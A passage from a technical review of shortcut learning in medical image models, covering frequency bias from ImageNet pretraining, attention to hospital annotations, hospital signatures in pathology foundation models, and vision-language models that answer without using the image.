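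*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, by Kina and Petersen, includes a reversed-correlation test. In the training data, 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of those without a pneumothorax. In the test data, drains appeared only in patients without a pneumothorax. A DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet and then fully fine-tuned had an AUC of 0.23. Two medical foundation models with frozen backbones, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, had AUCs of 0.57 and 0.64.

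This looks like a large advantage for medical pretraining, but the networks also differed in architecture and in whether the backbone was frozen. Jabbour and colleagues had found that freezing alone can reduce reliance on a shortcut. Testing a frozen ImageNet DenseNet or a fully fine-tuned MedImageInsight would have helped separate these explanations. The foundation models also had lower AUCs when the drains matched the diagnosis (about 0.89 and 0.90, compared with 0.995), as expected if they used the drains less.

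Larger clinical datasets might weaken the backbone's influence, but there is little evidence for this. Kina and Petersen trained the same DenseNet separately on 2,307 X-rays from the first collection and 8,460 from a second. Its reversed AUC was 0.23 with the first and 0.50 with the second. Dataset size may not explain the difference, because they had kept only images from the first collection that a drain detector classified with high confidence, which probably made the drains unusually easy to recognise.

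### Has anyone isolated inherited reliance?

A clinical study would need to repeat the comparison that Salman and colleagues made with photographs. It would test for reliance on a cue that did not help predict the labels in the target data, with a network trained from scratch as the control.

The 0% step in the experiment by Juodelyte and colleagues comes close to separating the two. At that step, no training image had a tag or had been denoised, so the networks for both cues learned from the same clean CT slices. At test time, all the healthy slices had the artefact, either a tag or denoising, depending on the test. The ImageNet network had an AUC of 0.84 with tags and 0.70 with denoising. The RadImageNet network had 0.84 and 0.83.

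The ImageNet network must therefore have responded to at least one artefact that was absent from its clinical training data. Either denoising raised the scores of healthy slices or the tag lowered them. This response could be inherited from ImageNet, but it could also come from the clinical data. The network may have learned from the clean CT slices that a certain fine texture indicates health, which denoising would remove. Testing a randomly initialised network could distinguish the two explanations, but the team gives no figure for one at this step. The equal scores of 0.84 provide no evidence that the sensitivity to lettering suspected to come from ImageNet affects diagnosis when lettering does not help predict the diagnosis in the clinical data.

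The transformer study by Muhumuza and Kalenzi has the opposite gap. The response to corner text was clearly inherited, but the study did not show that the diagnosis depended on it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, likewise notes that finding information about scanners and hospitals in a model's features does not show that the model uses it.

Jabbour and colleagues could have tested for inherited reliance with a small change to their design. They had backbones that had learned to associate a filter with pneumonia, but they always adapted them to heart failure data that contained its own false link. They could have adapted the same backbones to heart failure images with a single filter strength, then changed the filter on the test images. This would have shown whether the old association still affected the scores.

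## Why would features learned from photographs respond to medical artefacts?

Recognising objects in photographs takes fine detail and sometimes lettering. Noise and denoising change the fine detail of a medical image, and hospital labels add lettering, so a backbone trained on photographs may respond to these artefacts from the start. The evidence for fine detail is good, because when researchers edited the pretraining images, the models' reliance on it changed as predicted. The evidence for lettering is weaker. Networks trained on photographs respond to text, but it is unclear how much this affects the diagnoses of models pretrained on ImageNet.

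### Measuring a network's response to fine detail

The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and make up shading and large shapes. Grain, texture and sharp edges come from high-frequency waves, which change within a few pixels.

*Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging*, by Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues, measures the strength of each frequency with the power spectrum density, or PSD:

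PSD(ω) = ∫ |F(X)(ω cos φ, ω sin φ)| dφ, for φ from 0 to 2π

Here F(X) is the Fourier transform of image X, ω is the frequency and φ is the direction of the waves. The integral adds up the waves of one frequency in every direction. Repeating this for every frequency gives a curve from coarse patterns to fine ones.

The same formula can describe a network. A gradient map shows, for each pixel, how much the network's loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The map's PSD is the network's "learning priority". A high value at some frequency means that patterns of that fineness strongly affect the loss. Lu and colleagues took this measure from *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (Lin, Gao and Sang, 2022).

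A linear model that scores a row of four pixels has the gradient map (p − y) · w, a multiple of its weights w. If the weights are (1, 1, 1, 1), the map is flat and the learning priority is entirely at the lowest frequency. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.4, while a grain pattern of (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) leaves it unchanged. If the weights are (1, −1, 1, −1), the learning priority is at the highest frequency, so the grain raises the score by 0.4 and the brightening has no effect. If grain were correlated with disease in the training data, only the second model could use it straight away.

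### Changing the photographs changes the shortcut

Lu and colleagues pretrained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet and another on RadImageNet, then fine-tuned each on two small tasks: separating benign from malignant findings on CT and detecting injured knee ligaments on MRI. Each task had 375 training images and 125 validation images, with 1,033 test images for CT and 871 for MRI. The team added an artefact, noise for CT and denoising for MRI, to some of the positive training images and, in the reversed test, to all the negative images.

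The ImageNet and RadImageNet networks did about equally well on ordinary test images, but the ImageNet networks did worse on the reversed test. Even before any medical training, the ImageNet network responded more to middle and high frequencies, and the RadImageNet network more to low ones. To find the frequencies of each artefact, the team subtracted the original images from the altered ones and calculated the power spectral density of the difference. Most of the power was in the middle and high frequencies, where the ImageNet network was more sensitive.

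Fine-tuning moved the peaks to higher frequencies, but each network's overall profile still resembled its backbone's. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the early layers, which Raghu and colleagues had found to change little during fine-tuning. The small training sets may also have contributed, since a network has less opportunity to change on 375 images than on 200,000.

With only two backbones, the match between learning priority and artefact could be a coincidence. To test this, the team changed the learning priority by editing the pretraining images, as mentioned in the previous section. They removed the fine detail from ImageNet and "whitened" RadImageNet, which means giving every wave in an image the same strength, then restoring the image's original average brightness and contrast. Coarse patterns normally dominate an image, so whitening makes the fine detail relatively much stronger.

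| Pretraining images | Frequencies with the stronger response | Result on the reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Middle and high | Relied on the artefact |
| ImageNet without fine detail | Low | As robust as RadImageNet, or more so |
| RadImageNet | Low | More robust than ImageNet |
| Whitened RadImageNet | No longer weak at high frequencies | Relied on the artefact |

Both edits changed the reliance in the predicted direction, which is much stronger evidence than the original correlation. However, the ImageNet edit also changed the task. Similar categories were hard to tell apart without fine detail, so the team merged the 1,000 categories into three: living things, man-made objects and miscellaneous. The network may have become more robust partly because this task was simpler. Whitening RadImageNet did not require new categories, so it is the better test. All the results come from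 one architecture and two artefacts with similar frequencies.

### Why photographs might have this effect

Lu and colleagues do not establish which properties of unedited photographs produce ImageNet's profile. Lin and colleagues partly answer this question with experiments on CIFAR-10. Early in training, the frequencies a network prioritised followed the PSD of its training images. The network concentrated on low frequencies at first and shifted to high ones within about 20 passes through the data.

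Lin and colleagues then strengthened the fine detail in the photographs, either in the same way for every category or with a different pattern for each. Early in training, the learning priority followed the new PSD in both versions, but the networks differed in what they eventually learned. On test images reduced to their higher frequencies, accuracy was 68.2% with a separate pattern for each category and 15.5% with a shared one, compared with 27.2% for a network trained on the original photographs. The amount of fine detail therefore affects what a network responds to early in training, but the network learns to classify by that detail only if it helps to separate the categories.

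This could explain the difference between the two backbones. Fine detail helps to separate ImageNet's many similar categories, which is why Lu and colleagues had to merge those categories after removing the detail. Scanner noise is probably much less useful for separating RadImageNet's diagnoses, so training on RadImageNet does little to make a network respond to it.

Other studies disagree on how much ImageNet networks depend on fine detail. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for small sets of frequencies that were enough to identify a category. Both convolutional networks and transformers could recognise some categories from about 5% of the frequencies in a photograph, and these frequencies mostly corresponded to textures.

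Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time from photographs. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shapes. By this measure, the network depends far more on local shape than on texture.

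That result is compatible with the work on medical images. Smoothing tests whether a network needs fine detail to recognise a photograph, while learning priority measures how strongly the network would react if that detail changed. A network could recognise most photographs without their grain and still have features that respond to grain. Clinical training can use those features if grain happens to predict the diagnosis.

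### Where frequency fails to explain the results

A backbone that responds mainly to low frequencies should be less affected by noise on X-rays, yet the RadImageNet networks relied on it about as much as the ImageNet ones. Juodelyte and colleagues suggest this is because RadImageNet lacks X-rays. The PSD is poorly suited to checking that explanation because it combines waves from all directions, which loses much of the difference between specks on an X-ray and streaks on a CT scan.

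Some artefacts also consist mostly of low frequencies. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines microscope images of tissue, along with images of fabrics, terrain and other subjects that people recognise by texture. Networks trained from scratch relied mainly on a few low frequencies, which the team attributes to background features such as shading and camera effects. Removing them from the training and test images improved accuracy by up to 10% on familiar kinds of image and up to 40% on altered ones.

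Foundation models with frozen backbones, including models pretrained on microscope images, sometimes had the same problem. If a shortcut works best when it matches the frequencies a backbone already responds to, pretraining on RadImageNet may not protect a network against uneven lighting, and could even make the network more sensitive to it. Lu and colleagues did not test this kind of artefact.

The frequency explanation also fits text labels poorly, because the sharp edges of letters contain a wide range of frequencies, and a label's shape and position also help to identify it. Features that respond to lettering could explain the response to labels more directly.

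### Lettering in photographs

ImageNet contains plenty of text, some of it there by accident. Many of its photographs of cartons carry Chinese watermarks. According to *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), a domain name or timestamp also often appears in the bottom-right corner. A hospital label in the corner of an X-ray looks quite similar.

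Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, tested 20 networks pretrained on ImageNet, including a DenseNet-121, the architecture used in CheXNet. They added random strings of seven characters to 998 photographs and measured how well each of a network's outputs separated the marked images from the originals. Chinese characters had the strongest effect, and they affected categories with no obvious link to writing, such as "broom", "apron" and "safe". In one network, 285 of the 1,000 category outputs were sensitive to Chinese characters.

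The categories most sensitive to Latin letters were ones where text is expected, such as "web site" and "book jacket". Responding to letters is a reasonable way to recognise a book jacket, but the same feature can become a shortcut on an X-ray.

A new classifier trained on frozen features can inherit the response to watermark text. Bykov and colleagues froze a DenseNet-161 and trained a new final layer to sort photographs into the 256 categories of another collection. Some of the new outputs also responded to Chinese characters. Dropping the 0.5% of backbone features most sensitive to the characters greatly reduced this response, and dropping up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy. However, the target images were photographs, and hospital labels rarely use Chinese characters outside Chinese-speaking regions.

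### An attention head that favours a corner

Muhumuza and Kalenzi looked for a similar response to the text on chest X-rays. They used ViT-Base/16, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. The network divides an image into 196 square patches and has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. Each head gives every patch a weight, called attention, that determines how much information the head takes from that patch. Muhumuza and Kalenzi measured the attention that contributes to the network's summary of the whole image.

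One head in the eighth layer, L8H10, stood out. On the first X-ray examined, it gave 34.6% of its attention to a single patch containing text in the top-left corner. An even split would have given each patch about 0.5%. In 123 of 200 COVID-19 X-rays (62%), patches in that corner received, on average, more than twice as much of the head's attention as patches in the centre of the image, where the lungs are. The same was true of 79% of a sample of 200 images from ChestX-ray14. Two other transformers had heads that behaved similarly on the COVID-19 X-rays.

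The network had no clinical training at this stage, so the behaviour must come from its pretraining or architecture. The ratios can make it look more extreme than it was. In the 123 affected images, the corner received on average 57.5 times as much attention per patch as the lungs, largely because the lungs received almost none. The nine corner patches together received only about 15% of the head's attention.

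To test whether the annotations caused this behaviour, Muhumuza and Kalenzi replaced them with texture from the surrounding tissue, a technique called inpainting. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in those images, but not in the others. This is good evidence that the head responds to something about the annotations.

The features may respond to the artefacts' contrast, whether or not the artefacts contain letters. Covering the corner with a plain grey patch, which had no text on it, increased the attention the corner received. High contrast within the corner was also associated with the behaviour, but edge density was not. Inpainting removes the letters and the contrast together, so it cannot separate their effects. Muhumuza and Kalenzi call the head a "corner-contrast detector" as well as an annotation reader.

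Research on position bias helps explain how a head can single out a corner. A transformer receives its patches with no inherent order, so designers add to each patch a signal that encodes its location. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, by Bruintjes and van Gemert, estimates how much this signal contributes to a prediction, compared with the image itself. In a small transformer pretrained on ImageNet, the signal's share was about 0.2, which they consider medium to low.

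Information about a patch's position would help a network use a label that always appears in the same place, but it does not explain why the network would favour a corner to begin with. Objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the centre, so pretraining should, if anything, teach a network to give more weight to the centre.

### Does fine-tuning preserve the behaviour?

Muhumuza and Kalenzi next fine-tuned all the network's layers on chest X-rays. The head still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123 affected images (the 98.4% given earlier). It also began to do so in four others, raising the total from 123 to 125. A rise of two images is too small to support their suggestion that fine-tuning may have entrenched the shortcut, and the average ratio of corner to lung attention across all images fell from 35.6 to 29.2.

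The 98.4% figure is also a poor measure of how much the behaviour weakened. An image counted as affected if its ratio was above 2, so a ratio could fall from 50 to 5 without changing the count.

Fine-tuning also used only 200 images and 15 passes through them, with smaller steps for the earlier layers. The behaviour might not survive training on 100,000 X-rays, especially if the annotations were unrelated to the diagnosis. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that nothing in training discouraged the behaviour, because both annotations and disease rates vary between hospitals. They do not report how well the annotations predicted the diagnosis in their 200 images. They propose fine-tuning the network on matched sets of images with and without annotations, which would be a much better test.

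### Does the diagnosis depend on the head?

To test whether the head affects diagnoses, Muhumuza and Kalenzi disabled it in two public X-ray classifiers of the same type. If a classifier used the head to read annotations, disabling it should change more predictions for images with annotations than for those without.

| Classifier | Heads disabled | Predictions changed, affected images | Predictions changed, other images | p-value for the difference |
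|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five chest X-ray categories | L8H10 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Pneumonia or normal | L8H10 | 0.8% | 0% | 0.435 |
| Five chest X-ray categories | L8H10 and two others | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

None of the tests found a difference. Muhumuza and Kalenzi believe the network stores the information about annotations in many components, so the others compensate when a few are missing. If so, the shortcut is real but too widely distributed for the test to detect. They conclude that disabling three heads rules out the possibility that the signal is simply weak.

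But a classifier that ignores the annotations would explain the result equally well. Muhumuza and Kalenzi chose the two additional heads because those heads concentrated their attention on few patches, and did not show that either head favoured annotations. Disabling them is therefore weak evidence about whether the network has spare copies of the information. Muhumuza and Kalenzi also do not report whether L8H10 still favoured the corner in these two classifiers, which other people had fine-tuned.

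An attention head can give a patch a lot of attention without the network's output depending on it. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes how vision transformers often give a lot of attention to uninformative patches near the edge of an image. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that, in vision-language models, removing such patches changes the attention map but hardly affects the answers. This effect cannot fully explain L8H10, because that head's attention shifted when the annotations disappeared.

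The corner patch may also contain information from elsewhere in the image, because each layer mixes information between patches. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) found signs that transformers trained on ImageNet spread information about the main object into the background. By the eighth layer, a patch that started as hospital text could hold some information about the lungs.

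Disabling attention heads can reveal that a model depends on text. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied versions of CLIP, which can be misled by words written on a picture. They ranked the heads by how much attention each gave to text, then disabled those that made the models more vulnerable to such words, at most about a tenth of the total. Across their test sets, accuracy on photographs with misleading words rose by up to 31 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by at most 1.7 points.

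They also tested a CLIP-based model for melanoma. Misleading text in the images reduced its accuracy by up to 22%, and disabling the text-reading heads raised its accuracy on such images by up to 19.3%. Disabling heads can therefore reveal a shortcut even when the information is spread across several of them.

CLIP may be unusually dependent on text because it learns from captions. *SwordBench* (2026) suggests that DINOv2, which learns from images alone, does not learn to attend to overlaid words in the same way. An ImageNet classifier learns from category labels, so it is less likely than CLIP to learn what words mean, although it may still learn to detect them.

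A more direct test for the chest X-ray classifiers would be to compare their diagnoses before and after inpainting the annotations. If inpainting changed the diagnoses but disabling the heads did not, other components must be using the annotations. If inpainting did not change the diagnoses, the classifiers probably do not depend on the annotations. Muhumuza and Kalenzi had the inpainted images, but they report only the effect on attention.

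## Do foundation models trained on medical images avoid the problem?

Foundation models trained on medical images do not reliably avoid the problem. Medical images give a network better features for recognising disease than photographs do, but they also contain drains, hospital labels and differences in staining, and a network can learn those too. Most of the chest X-ray models tested so far detect a collapsed lung better when a drain is present, and pathology models can nearly always identify the hospital that prepared a tissue sample. A further weakness of general models that accept both text and images is that they can often answer a medical question without using the image.

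There were good reasons to expect foundation models trained on medical images to be less prone to shortcuts than networks pretrained on ImageNet. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of more than 150 studies, argues that ImageNet networks are limited because photographs differ from medical images in texture, structure and context. Pretraining on RadImageNet had already partly protected models against some artefacts, and foundation models learn from far more images than RadImageNet contains.

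### Chest drains again

In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six CLIP-based models whose pretraining data included chest X-rays. They used zero-shot classification, which doesn't require training a classifier. They compared the features of each X-ray with the features of two phrases, one naming the disease and one meaning "no findings", and turned the two similarities into a probability.

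Five of the six models were better at detecting a pneumothorax in images with chest drains than in images without them. The gap ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a score that combines precision with the share of cases found, adjusted for how common the disease is. The exception was CXR-CLIP, which could hardly detect the disease. Its AUC for pneumothorax on another dataset was 0.45, slightly worse than chance.

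Nobody had adapted these models to the test hospital's diagnoses, so if they relied on drains, they must have learned to do so in pretraining. A treated patient's image shows a drain, and the report often includes the word "pneumothorax", which would teach a model to connect the two. The models would then have inherited their reliance on drains from medical images and text instead of photographs. The gap alone does not prove this reliance, because treated patients may also have had larger pneumothoraces, which are easier to see.

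### Probing a network layer by layer

One way to look for a shortcut inside a network is to find the layer where its predictions become confident. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, attached small classifiers called probes to successive layers of a trained network. Each probe averages a layer's responses over the image and learns to predict the disease from them. The team measured a probe's confidence over a set of images X as

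C(X) = Σ |f(x) − 0.5|

where f(x) is the probability that the probe gives for image x. A prediction of 0.9 adds 0.4 to the total, and a prediction of 0.55 adds only 0.05. The measure ignores whether the prediction is right.

Boland and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on ordinary chest X-rays and others on the same X-rays with an artefact that matched the pneumothorax label perfectly. When the artefact was faint noise across the whole image, probes on the network trained with it were far more confident than probes on the clean network, starting in the earliest layers. When the artefact was a small square, the difference became large only in later layers. They suggest that a network can detect noise with very little processing but has to build up a detector for a shape.

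The biased networks certainly used these artefacts. They found almost every pneumothorax that came with the artefact and almost none that came without it.

Pedersen and colleagues applied the method to MedCLIP, one of the six models in the zero-shot study. They attached 17 probes to its frozen image network, a ResNet-50, and trained them to detect pneumothorax on ChestX-ray14. The final probe had an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without them. That gap is much smaller than the one Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found for the reproduction of CheXNet.

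However, the two gaps may not be comparable. Pedersen and colleagues also sorted the images without a pneumothorax by whether they showed a drain, so their drain group had 1,692 images with the disease and 10,494 without it. Recognising drains does not help a model rank images that all show one, so a model could rely heavily on drains and still do about equally well in both groups. A reversed-correlation test, like the one Kina and Petersen ran, would better show how much a model relies on drains.

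The probes' confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks of the network and then rose, much as it had with the artificial squares. Pedersen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a localised shortcut. But confidence rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 in pneumothorax cases both with and without drains, and a network would probably also need its later layers to recognise a collapsed lung. Boland and colleagues could compare each biased network with a clean one, but MedCLIP has no clean version.

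The final probe was also poorly calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, about 30% of the images given a 30% probability of disease show the disease. Pedersen and colleagues found that the probe's predictions were overconfident, which could reflect reliance on an easy cue. However, 3.1% of the training images and 10.4% of the test images showed a pneumothorax, and a difference that large can worsen calibration by itself.

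The drain labels may be unreliable too. Sourget and colleagues used a neural network to label drains in the images without a pneumothorax, and Pedersen and colleagues reused those labels. Of the five images they inspected, three contained a drain but were labeled as having none. Five images are too few to estimate the error rate, but frequent errors would weaken the comparisons in both studies.

### Differences between patient groups

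Medical pretraining can also make a model's features more sensitive to who the patient is. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) examined a model trained first on photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Outside users can obtain its features but not its weights, so they must use it as a frozen backbone. The team compared it with a DenseNet-121 that started from ImageNet weights and was then fully trained on CheXpert.

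They reduced each model's features to a few main directions of variation and looked at the three most closely related to disease. Along those three, the features differed significantly between patients of different sex or race in 10 of 12 comparisons for the foundation model and 4 of 12 for the DenseNet.

Classifiers built on the foundation model were also less accurate overall, and their accuracy varied more between groups. The team scored them by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. Their scores for women were 6.8% to 7.8% below the average across groups when recognising X-rays with no abnormality, and their scores for Black patients were 10.7% to 11.6% below the average when detecting fluid around the lungs.

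Pretraining on X-rays evidently did not guarantee equal performance, but it may not have caused the whole difference. All of the DenseNet's weights could adapt to CheXpert, while the foundation model stayed frozen. But unfreezing a model does not always make it fairer. In *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025), full fine-tuning on balanced data made one model fairer and the others less fair.

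### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

The most systematic evidence comes from pathology, the study of diseased tissue. A laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue, stains it and scans it at high magnification. Software then divides the scan into small square patches. Hospitals use different staining procedures and scanners, so each hospital's slides have recognisable features.

Foundation models for pathology learn from thousands to millions of slides, mostly by self-supervision. Self-supervision rewards features that capture any recurring pattern, whether it comes from a tumour or a dye.

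De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a "robustness index" to measure which kind of pattern dominates. They took 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres, and found the 50 patches whose features were most similar to those of each one. They then calculated

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same hospital)

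with both counts added up over all the patches. If an average patch has 30 neighbours with its cancer type and 40 from its hospital, the index is 0.75. A value above 1 means that cancer type matters more than hospital.

Of the ten foundation models tested, only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. Simple classifiers trained on the models' features identified the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy, depending on the model, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%. Identifying the cancer type may be harder in principle, since a randomly chosen patch does not always contain enough information to do so.

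A neighbour that shares both the cancer type and the hospital adds to both counts, and so reveals little about which of them brought the patches together. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, therefore used a stricter index in their benchmark, PathoROB:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO counts neighbours with the same tissue type from another hospital, and OS counts neighbours with another tissue type from the same hospital. The new index runs from 0 to 1, with biology dominating above 0.5, so its values are not comparable with the older index's. The benchmark covers 28 tissue classes from 34 medical centres. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that all 20 models tested fell short of full robustness, with scores from 0.463 to 0.877 in the preprint.

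The stricter index has a weakness of its own. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that on Camelyon, a set of lymph node slides from two Dutch hospitals, most patches had no SO or OS neighbour among their 11 nearest. Only 10% to 46% of the patches counted towards the score, and the share depended on the model. The team proposed a margin that covers every patch:

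margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

Here d_SO and d_OS are the average distances to the five nearest neighbours of each kind. If those distances are 0.2 and 0.3, the margin is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. A negative margin means the patch lies closer to different tissue from its own hospital than to the same tissue from the other one.

The table compares six pathology models and DINOv2-B, which was trained only on everyday images. The last four columns are Grisi and colleagues' results on Camelyon.

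| Model | Original index (de Jong and colleagues) | Accuracy, tumour or normal | Accuracy, which hospital | PathoROB index | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 0.20 |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 98.0% | 94.4% | 0.751 | 0.16 |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.515 | 0.04 |
| UNI | 0.88 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.108 | −0.03 |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 95.5% | 100% | 0.009 | −0.20 |
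| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | −0.21 |
| DINOv2-B | not tested | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.561 | 0.05 |

Grisi and colleagues tested 20 pathology models, and 13 had a positive median margin on Camelyon. The models did better on two other datasets, where at most one had a negative median. But on all three datasets, every model had a negative average margin on the worst tenth of patches. A model can therefore score well overall even though the hospital still dominates for some patches.

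### Does training on pathology help?

DINOv2-B had no pathology training, yet its features identified the hospital for 91.2% of patches, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the reason is that the patches from Utrecht are much more purple than those from Nijmegen, and a network can respond to colour without having seen a tissue slide.

Training on pathology images did not remove the hospital signal. The hospital could be predicted from the features of all 20 pathology models at least as accurately as from those of DINOv2-B, which was trained on everyday images, and accuracy reached 99.9% or more for seven of them. Pathology training also improved tumour recognition, but in many models it strengthened the hospital signal more. By median margin, DINOv2-B was more robust than 11 of the 20 models. For those 11, replacing everyday images with medical ones seems to have made the problem worse,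 although the models also differ in size and training method.

The best pathology models show that this outcome is avoidable. In *HERO*, Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) report an average PathoROB index of 0.892 for the HERO model, developed by their company, Caris Life Sciences, compared with 0.861 for Virchow2. HERO was trained on about 575,000 slides and Virchow2 on 3.1 million, so training on more slides does not guarantee a higher index. Further training aimed at stain and scanner differences can also help. It raised the index of every model in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026).

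Even HERO is still quite sensitive to how a slide was made. Li, Amidi and colleagues also used a dataset in which laboratories had restained and rescanned the same tissue, which rules out differences between patients. When both stain and scanner changed, HERO ranked the matching patch among the ten most similar only 28% of the time, compared with 17% for the next best model.

### When does the hospital change the diagnosis?

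Information can be present in a model's features without affecting its diagnoses. A Berlin experiment, reported in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024), tested whether it does affect them. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues froze nine pathology models and trained a final layer on each to tell tumour from normal tissue, using slides from the same two Dutch hospitals. They used 30,000 training patches each time and changed only how the tumours were divided between the hospitals.

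The reversed-correlation test used normal patches only from Nijmegen and tumour patches only from Utrecht. Accuracy was above 90% when half the training patches from each hospital were tumours. It was significantly lower when tumours made up 83% of the Nijmegen training patches and 17% of the Utrecht ones. It fell below 50%, worse than chance, when all the training tumours came from Nijmegen and all the normal tissue from Utrecht.

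The backbone's features were the same in every version, and a simple classifier could identify the hospital from them almost perfectly. That information did little harm when the training data was balanced, which fits inherited sensitivity to the hospital better than inherited reliance on it. The experiment did not include a network trained from scratch, so it could not measure how much the pretraining contributed.

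Adjusting the slides' colours to a common standard improved accuracy when the training data were skewed, but not to the level reached with balanced data, so colour is evidently only part of the signature. In the most extreme case, accuracy remained below 50%.

The loss of accuracy also depends on how strongly the hospital dominates the features. Grisi and colleagues ran a similar test on their 20 models, and those with higher margins lost less accuracy as the false link grew stronger. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orderings matched exactly, was between 0.88 and 0.93 on hospitals that had supplied training data and between 0.64 and 0.85 on new hospitals.

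The margin is still only a rough guide to how much accuracy a model loses. On a set of prostate biopsies, Grisi and colleagues compared four models that summarise whole slides instead of patches. MOOZY had a slightly negative median margin but lost the least accuracy when tested on data from the training hospitals. PRISM, the only model with a positive median, lost slightly more.

Individual errors are further evidence that diagnoses can depend on which hospital an image came from. De Jong and colleagues used a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours, and examined the neighbours that caused its mistakes. If the hospital had no influence, a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the same hospital as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, the figure was above 95% among the closest ones. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind much of the PathoROB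 work, describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the classifier had associated with healthy tissue.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports more reassuring results for soft tissue tumours. Several foundation models handled changes in stain and scanner well, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. But it is easier for a model to handle an unfamiliar stain than to ignore one that predicted the diagnosis throughout training.

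Chest X-ray models may also encode information without using it for diagnosis. Sourget and colleagues could predict a patient's sex from MedImageInsight's features with an AUC of 0.98, yet the gaps in diagnostic performance between men and women were small across the six models. Even equal performance would not rule out a shortcut, since a model could use sex in ways that help and harm both groups equally.

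### Answering without the image

Chatbots and other general vision-language models learn from huge amounts of text, which teaches them medical facts but also which answers usually follow which questions. A model asked about a medical image can then answer from the wording of the question alone. Researchers test for this by removing or changing the image and checking whether the answer changes.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then replaced each X-ray with one for which the opposite answer was correct. One model answered yes whatever the image showed. Another changed its answers, but not in line with the correct ones. Four others did use the image, but after the swap they repeated about half of their originally correct answers, which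 were now wrong.

A medical model that was given only the text of the questions was right 55.3% of the time, more often than two of the models that were given the X-rays. On questions that required the image, the best vision-language model was only about 10 percentage points more accurate than the text-only model.

Exam questions give a model even more text to work with. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions from Polish specialist exams, leaving out the image, the question or both. The models gained more from the question than from the image, and did worse on questions that depended mainly on the image. They beat chance even when they were given only the answer choices.

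A model can legitimately use the text of a question, since a patient's age and symptoms are real evidence that a doctor would use too. But a model that chooses correctly from the answer options alone is taking a shortcut, because it has no information about the patient. An exam score that includes such answers overstates how well the model reads images.

Comparing total scores with and without images can also miss part of the problem, because some answers may improve while others get worse. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese licensing exams, therefore tracks each of its 2,579 image questions separately, distinguishing those a model answers correctly only with the image from those it answers correctly only without it.

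Newer and more capable models have not solved the problem. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers erased lesions from medical images and asked models what they saw. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra still reported between 36.8% and 66.2% of the erased lesions. The problem persisted in all six settings the team tried on 150 cases, including a prompt that urged caution, solved examples, the highest image resolution and the largest reasoning budget.

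The general models may have been relying on what such images usually show. Some of their answers could still be justified, because an edited image might contain traces of the lesion or other signs of the disease. But a specialised model, MedScope-4B, reported only 7.4% of the erased lesions, so the edited images probably contained little evidence of this kind.

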